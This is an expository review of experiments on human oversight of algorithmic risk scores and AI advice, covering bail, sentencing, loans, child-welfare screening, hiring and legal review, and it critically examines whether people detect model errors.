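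In the Update condition of Green and Chen's second experiment, participants predicted both before and after seeing the risk score. They did better this way than with any other presentation of the score. The table shows how much they closed the gap in Brier score between unaided participants and the model.

| | Pretrial | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Plain score | 46% | 68% |
| Prediction first, then score | 60% | 82% |

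The improvement over the plain score was statistically significant in both settings, but only about 0.01 on the Brier score. Green and Chen estimate that people shown the plain score would have done just as well if the model had been about 1% better. For defendants, the result (0.782) was hardly better than answering 30% every time (0.781).

Much of the benefit seems to have come from training, since seeing the scores on earlier cases improved even participants' first predictions. This may also explain why predicting first did not improve accuracy in the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, whose participants already knew the rearrest rate.

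Racial gaps also shrank. Participants' average deviation from the score differed by 0.6 percentage points between Black and white defendants, compared with 2.3 with the plain score. The gap in influence was smaller too, but this may be partly because Green and Chen measured influence differently in this condition.

Participants in the Update condition relied on the score no more when it was accurate than when it was inaccurate, so they showed no sign of detecting its errors. The experiment could have missed a modest ability by chance, but the results give no reason to think that predicting first helps people detect errors.

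### Showing the score only when it should help

Seeing a score can also make a person's good prediction worse. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Gali Noti and Yiling Chen reanalysed the Update data and found that people's first predictions were closer to the outcome than the score was in 36% of cases. In about a third of those cases, people made their prediction worse after seeing the score. Noti and Chen therefore built a system that withholds the score when it seems unlikely to help.

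A second model was trained to predict whether a person or the risk assessment would come closer to the outcome. Its training data were 6,250 predictions by the unaided participants in Green and Chen's first experiment, and its inputs were the defendant's profile (without race or gender), the risk score and the person's own prediction. In the new experiment, each participant made a prediction first. If the second model predicted that the score would be closer, the participant saw the score and could revise. Otherwise the first answer stood.

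Noti and Chen tested this on 1,096 Mechanical Turk workers, who each assessed 50 defendants in one of five conditions:

| When participants saw the risk score | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| At random times | 0.755 |
| After every first prediction | 0.770 |
| When the second model expected it to help | 0.781 |
| When it really was closer to the outcome | 0.825 |
| Risk assessment alone | about 0.80 |

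Selective advice was significantly better than constant advice. The second model was right 74% of the time about whether to show the score, and participants saw it for only 37% of their predictions. The score also had more influence on them, at 0.81 compared with 0.32 when it appeared every time. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect because, among participants who saw scores at random times, those who saw fewer also followed them more closely.

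0.825 is not a realistic target, because the researchers had to know the outcome to decide when to show the score. They showed it exactly when it was closer to the outcome than the participant's answer was, so whether it appeared revealed something about the outcome. If a participant answered 60% and a score of 30% then appeared, the defendant must have complied.

Noti and Chen conclude that people with selective advice did about as well as the risk assessment. These people did worse on the Brier score but better on a linear score, which is 1 minus the gap between prediction and outcome (0.622 compared with about 0.60). The linear score is a poor basis for this claim because it rewards extreme answers. The experiment used the same 300 defendants as Green and Chen's second experiment, of whom 32.3% committed a violation, so answering 0% every time would have earned about 0.68. On the Brier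 score, people with selective advice only matched the result of answering 30% every time.

Much of what the second model learned may come from the fact that most defendants comply, so the lower of a participant's prediction and the score is usually closer to the outcome. A system could therefore choose well by showing the score mainly to people who have guessed high, without identifying any faulty scores. The errors fit this explanation. At a threshold of 30%, participants given selective advice had a lower false positive rate than those given constant advice (23% compared with 38%), but they missed more of the defendants who committed violations (51% compared with 42%).

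Constant advice also made people imitate the risk assessment. The assessment never gave a score of 0%, and participants who saw every score almost never predicted 0% themselves. Unaided participants predicted 0% in 10.5% of cases, and those with selective advice did so in 11.0%. Noti and Chen regard predicting 0% as a human strength worth preserving because these predictions were more accurate than participants' average, although low forecasts tend to earn good Brier scores anyway.

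Selective advice relies on a second model to evaluate the risk score. That model uses the same record as the first, so it is no more likely to detect a mistyped number of arrests.

### Keeping the judgments separate

Another way to avoid the problem is never to show people the advice. Berger and colleagues propose a procedure in which a person and a model judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If not, a second person, who also hasn't seen the model's answer, decides. The result always matches a majority vote among the model and two people, but the second person only has to judge the disputed cases.

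Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure using answers from earlier experiments. For rearrest, they used the predictions that Fogliato's participants made before seeing each score, and paired every participant with every other who had judged the same case. The procedure was 5.8 percentage points more accurate than participants who had seen the advice and revised their answers. It needed a second person in 38% of cases. The judgments were not fully independent, because these participants had seen the model's scores on earlier cases.

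Across the ten datasets Berger and colleagues studied, the procedure was more accurate on average than giving people advice. The table shows what happened in the roughly 34% of cases where the first person and the model disagreed.

| Who settles the disagreement | Sides with the model when it is right | Sides with the model when it is wrong | Correct answers out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the advice | 34% | 20% | 18 |
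| A second person, without the advice | 71% | 53% | 21 |

The second person was hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Converted to an AUC as before, the two rows give 0.62 and 0.63. People are reluctant to give up their own answers, but the second person had no earlier answer to defend and so sided with the model more often. This raised accuracy because the model was right in most disagreements.

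With the same change, the procedure catches fewer of the model's mistakes, since the second person rejected only 47% of the wrong answers. A court that adopted the procedure could still expect more correct predictions overall.

The 21 correct answers are also no more than people would get by always accepting the model's answer. Two people can overrule the model only by both disagreeing with it. If each person is right with probability *p* and all errors are independent, this improves on the model only when the model's accuracy is below

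*p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)

For people who are right 60% of the time, the limit is 69%. The model in the rearrest data was right 67% of the time. That leaves little room for improvement, and even less if the two people tend to make the same mistakes.

In *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) trained statistical models to predict reoffending by combining the COMPAS scores and crowd predictions from Dressel and Farid's study. The best combined model reached an AUC of only 0.60 on the 32% of defendants about whom COMPAS and the crowd disagreed. A model that used the defendants' profiles and the crowd's predictions but not COMPAS reached 0.59.

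Tan and colleagues found that the defendants COMPAS judged correctly were similar in age and criminal record to those the crowd judged correctly. Even with both predictions for each defendant and training on the outcomes, the models could barely identify the correct one. A layperson reading one profile has less information. However, there were only about 320 disputed cases, so the models could have missed a subtle pattern.

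### Asking several models

People could seek second opinions from AI, as they often do from human experts. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how the number of AI advisers affects people's judgments, in an experiment conducted in Japanese with 260 online workers. Each participant judged 50 cases of one of three kinds: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a Broward County defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater wanted to meet a partner again. Participants answered, read the predictions and reasons of one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again.

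The advisers were small decision trees, each correct on exactly 35 of the 50 cases, and GPT-4o turned their explanations into ordinary sentences. Participants were more accurate with three advisers than with one on the income task (73.7% compared with 70.6%) and the dating task (a median of 68% compared with 64%). Five advisers were not significantly better than one on either task. On the reoffending task, the number of advisers made no significant difference, but each group had fewer than 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

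Participants who predicted income with three advisers were more accurate than any single adviser. They may not have added anything to the advice, because the majority view of three advisers can also be more accurate than each adviser alone. If the advisers' errors were independent, the majority would be right 78% of the time. The real figure was probably lower, since the advisers were trained on the same data.

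The results for reoffending show how participants responded to agreement among the advisers. The table covers cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the advice, or from the majority's advice if there were several advisers.

| Advisers | Switched when the advice was right | Switched when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One | 36% | 27% |
| Three, unanimous | 54% | 58% |
| Three, divided | 31% | 25% |

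Participants followed unanimous advisers much more often than divided ones. This is sensible if unanimous panels are right more often, and it can raise average accuracy. But when all three advisers agreed, participants were at least as likely to adopt a wrong answer as a right one. These rates are imprecise because each participant contributed few such cases.

Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that unanimous advice encourages over-reliance and that a single dissenting adviser reduces the pressure to conform. But participants still did not reliably detect errors. When five advisers split three to two, participants' answers were no more accurate after the advice than before, and their confidence fell. In a follow-up with another 88 people, giving three advisers names, photographs and a conversational tone did not significantly change accuracy or reliance.

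### Deciding in groups

Several people can also review the same advice together. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 93 individuals with 92 groups of two or three people. All saw defendants' profiles and COMPAS predictions of whether each would reoffend. After practising with feedback, they judged six defendants, earning $0.40 for each correct answer. Group members discussed each case in an online chat and had to agree on an answer.

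| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 63% | 53% | 55.3% |
| Groups | 76% | 68% | 57.8% |

The difference in accuracy between groups and individuals was not statistically significant. Groups accepted more of the COMPAS advice than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and the gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong advice was slightly smaller. Discussion therefore increased reliance on COMPAS without improving error detection.

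The chat records suggest that one reason is how groups used the COMPAS prediction. Some opened with it and spent the discussion defending or attacking it. Others used it to settle disagreements. One participant wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine". The model was then breaking ties between people who had all seen its answer, whereas Berger's procedure has a person break ties between another person and a model.

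In one promising result, groups were more confident in their answers than individuals when they correctly rejected wrong advice, but not when they wrongly rejected right advice. In a further analysis, Chiang and colleagues found that groups whose members had judged defendants differently beforehand relied less on COMPAS. Those groups were not more accurate, so their lower reliance again looks like general scepticism.

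Groups also treated Black and white defendants more equally by one measure. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate for Black defendants than for white defendants, while the gap for groups was 1.8 points (*p* = 0.028). Two other main measures of fairness did not differ significantly between groups and individuals, and the difference in accuracy gaps would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three measures. The assignment was also not fully random, because 22 of the individuals had originally been assigned to groups that failed to form.

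### Whether any arrangement beats the model

In most of these experiments, a person with advice did better than a person alone but no better than the model. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found the same pattern across a much wider range of tasks in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each difference in standard deviations to compare tasks with different measures of success.

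| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, when the person was better alone | +0.46 |

A person and an AI together can do better than either alone, but mainly when the person is better at the task than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time on both bird identification and fake hotel reviews. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They identified fake hotel reviews correctly 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing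 when to trust their own judgment.

This explanation fits the law school and dot-motion experiments, in which people could sometimes see the answer for themselves. It gives less reason to expect improvement in risk prediction, where laypeople are usually somewhat less accurate than the model. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference on average. They recommend dividing the work so that the AI does only the parts it does better. Only three of the 106 experiments fixed such a division in advance, and the average result in those three was positive but not statistically significant.

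For risk prediction, no arrangement described here clearly beats the model. People who predicted first and people who received selective advice both did about 0.02 worse than the model on the Brier score. Chiang's groups were right 57.8% of the time, compared with 56.7% for COMPAS on the profiles in the experiment, but a difference that small could easily be chance. COMPAS also did unusually badly on those profiles, which made it easy to match.

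However, the model alone is not always the best option. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* analyses a trial of a risk assessment tool at real bail hearings. It finds that the tool's recommendations did not improve the accuracy of the judge's cash bail decisions, and that replacing the judge with the tool or with a large language model would have made them less accurate.

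## Do the results hold for professionals?

Experiments with laypeople seem to be a fair guide to how judges use a risk score when the judges have little information about the case beyond what the model uses. Judges share many of laypeople's habits, and one judge in a field trial changed about as many decisions after seeing advice as online workers do. The experiments are a poor guide when professionals have information that can contradict the score, as some child-welfare caseworkers did. The evidence is weakest for loan officers, because the closest experiment gave bankers an artificial task.

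Online workers spend 10 or 15 seconds on a case and stand to lose a few cents. Judges and caseworkers have training, handle similar cases for years and may have to defend their decisions in public. These differences don't all make professionals better overseers. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites research in which accountability made people less likely to follow automated advice blindly. But many courts are short of time, and the paper also cites research suggesting that time pressure makes people more likely to follow such advice blindly.

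### Habits that judges share with laypeople

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list experiments in which jurors and professional magistrates were prone to anchoring, neglect of base rates and bias against members of other groups. Judges also tend to use fewer facts than they claim. In one bail experiment, a simple rule that used only two facts best described the decisions of about three quarters of the participants.

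Court records also show that judges sometimes predict risk poorly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. The judges seemed to give the current charge too much weight, so they were harsh on low-risk defendants facing serious charges and lenient on high-risk defendants facing minor ones.

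Some judges also respond to advice differently depending on the defendant's race. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Virginia judges who departed from a sentencing tool's advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that Kentucky judges overrode a risk tool's low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. Both patterns resemble what Green and Chen call disparate interactions. But they come from court records, so unobserved differences between cases may explain part of them.

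### Poverty and risk at sentencing

An experiment with 340 judges avoided that problem by keeping the case the same. In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) asked each judge to sentence one fictional defendant convicted of a drug offence. They randomly varied whether he was poor or affluent and whether the judge received risk assessment information. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* gives the estimated chance that a judge would send him to jail or prison:

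| | Poor defendant | Affluent defendant |
|---|---|---|
| No risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| Risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% |

If the four groups were equal in size, the overall rate was about 53% with or without the risk information. A study that compared only overall rates would have found no effect, even though the information reversed which defendant the judges treated more harshly.

Skeem and colleagues suggest that judges first saw poverty as a partial excuse for the crime, and that the risk information led them to see poverty as a sign of future crime. The judges' sentences fit this account but can't confirm it. As in Green and Chen's experiment on decisions, the judges may have changed their estimate of the risk, the weight they gave it, or both.

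The true effect may also be much smaller. With about 85 judges in each group, the 30-point difference between the two changes has a standard error of about 11 points. Skeem and colleagues chose a borderline case in which judges had a lot of discretion, and they expect weaker effects in real courtrooms. Their experiment supports the general finding from studies of laypeople that the same score can affect two groups differently, but it doesn't test whether judges can recognise a wrong score.

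### A trial with a judge in Wisconsin

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports early results from a randomised trial at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to rate the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A formula turns these ratings into a recommendation for either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. Court employees gave the judge this information only when the case number was even.

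The judge had more information than the tool. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the events that led to the arrest. The defence sometimes described the defendant's job, family and ties to the area, and the prosecution sometimes added details about the arrest or criminal record.

In the first 1,891 cases, the judge released 75% of defendants without cash bail when the recommendation was missing and 74% when it was present. The recommendation did affect which defendants had to pay. According to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge couldn't see it and in 24.5% when the judge could. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say the judge followed 70% of the recommendations, but that is the rate of agreement without seeing them.)

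Seeing the recommendation therefore removed about a fifth of the disagreements. In Grgić-Hlača's experiment with laypeople, advice also removed a net share of about a fifth, and in Fogliato's it removed about a tenth. The match with Grgić-Hlača's figure is partly luck, since the Wisconsin estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 32%. Still, there is no sign that the judge gave the advice much more or less weight than online workers do.

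These changes did not improve accuracy, and a separate analysis found no clear evidence that the judge chose well which recommendations to override. The judge still did better than the recommendations alone, whereas laypeople usually do worse.

That advantage may not come from detecting errors. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and the judge imposed it in about 25%. The researchers counted cash bail as a mistake if the defendant would have stayed out of trouble without it. Only about 6% of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime, so by that measure almost any reduction in cash bail would improve accuracy, even if the judge chose at random which defendants to spare it.

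Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this trial and other studies that algorithmic advice has so far had at most modest effects on judges. They find no sign of over-reliance and cite evidence from Virginia that the tool's influence declined over time. The conclusion about modest effects is well supported, but the one about over-reliance depends mostly on how often judges override advice, which doesn't show whether they override the right advice.

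### Recruiters and bankers with a biased AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals resist advice they know may be discriminatory. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much borrowed money to return. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower had returned more.

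One group decided alone, a second got advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third got advice from an AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed the grades it gave for gender and nationality.

Participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, but followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, but participants with an AI earned no more than those without one. Similarly, laypeople who combine a model's advice with their own judgment do worse than the model.

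The AI's advice had a weak influence, but it still changed who benefited. Without advice, participants favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, and the discriminatory AI turned it into a preference for men. Participants also favoured Germans when they decided alone, and the fair AI did not correct that.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) suggests that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. Its results show that a warning and visible evidence of bias didn't make these professionals rely on the advice less, but it is less clear that they failed to recognise the bias. Their pay depended on the applicants' performance, and the discriminatory AI was the more accurate of the two in the researchers' tests, so they had a financial reason to follow it anyway. In later interviews, professionals said they would put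 their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

The professionals also couldn't use much of their expertise in the task. A recruiter's experience does little to help them guess how many sums a stranger can solve, and a banker choosing between two short profiles has no bank statements to read. The average participant earned between €4 and €6. In these respects the professionals were much like online workers, which may be why they behaved similarly.

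### Faulty scores at a child-welfare hotline

The best evidence that professionals can catch errors comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, making some scores too low and others too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with the ones the tool should have produced. This allowed them to study faulty forecasts, whereas most errors in the lay experiments were due to chance.

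Workers often made up for scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of the underestimated cases for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. Those extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since more than half of the underestimated cases sent for investigation led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

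Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. The tool labelled the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation. They closed 43% of the cases that were wrongly labelled mandatory and fewer than 34% of those that were correctly labelled.

The workers had heard the call or had notes of what the caller said, and they could look up the family's records, which contained the correct history even when the tool had counted it as zero. Participants in the lay experiments had no second source like this. The workers had also learned to assess cases before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether workers hired later would do as well.

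The workers may not have known which scores were wrong. Someone who ignored the score and relied only on the call and the records would also have investigated more of the underestimated cases. The workers didn't ignore it completely, because the share of truly high-risk cases they investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards. But De-Arteaga and colleagues say workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which suggests that they compensated for it without identifying it. The result for families was much the same as if the workers had identified the fault, but the fault in the county's tool could continue.

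A study of Maryland judges, which De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe, found a different imbalance in cases where people had miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow ones that were too low. Professionals may resist an error more easily when it conflicts with what they already fear or prefer. Accepting an error can do harm, since a hotline worker who trusts a score that is too low may leave a child in danger.

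### Extra information can also mislead

Having more information than the model does not help every professional. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study of 62 judges, in which some made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose case reports mentioned aggravating circumstances or a violent charge involving an adult victim. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although this does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial.

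Both groups had access to facts that the algorithm lacked, but only one group used them well. Experiments that give laypeople short profiles can't predict which judges will use such facts well.

### Answers that reviewers can check

Reviewers did much better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, an experiment by Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026). A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond. The participants were 66 law students, not court staff. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 debt cases from Los Angeles, taking up to ten minutes per case, and decided whether the files met seven legal requirements, such as evidence for the date of the last payment. Half of the reviews came from students who had an assistant built on a large language model. It gave a recommendation on each requirement and linked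 to the supporting passages.

Averaged over the seven requirements, the students were right 88.4% of the time alone and 93.7% with the assistant. The assistant alone was right 92.7% of the time. The students' one-point lead over the assistant could be due to chance, but even matching such an accurate adviser requires being very good at spotting its errors. By the rule for useful overrides, the students must have rejected wrong recommendations about 13 times as often as right ones. The individuals in Chiang's experiment on reoffending rejected wrong advice only about 1.3 times as often as right advice.

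Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but students without it did slightly better on the same items. The assisted students therefore still relied on it somewhat too much, but its correct recommendations helped them more than this over-reliance hurt them.

The obvious explanation for the difference from risk prediction is that students could check the answers, such as a doubtful payment date, in the documents. The experiment partly supports this. Students without the assistant or its citations still got most of the difficult items right, so the files must have contained enough to find the answers. The experiment can't show whether the citations helped, because no group received recommendations without them. Legal education, the training session and the longer time per case could also have contributed, but the experiment didn't vary any of these.

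Having more time and a checklist may have helped more than being a professional. Worledge and colleagues also examined 92 real requests for default judgment and found six with defects serious enough to prevent one. The court had granted all six. Its attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. The students without an assistant had more than twice as much time and a checklist of what to look for, and they rejected 73% of the cases with such defects.
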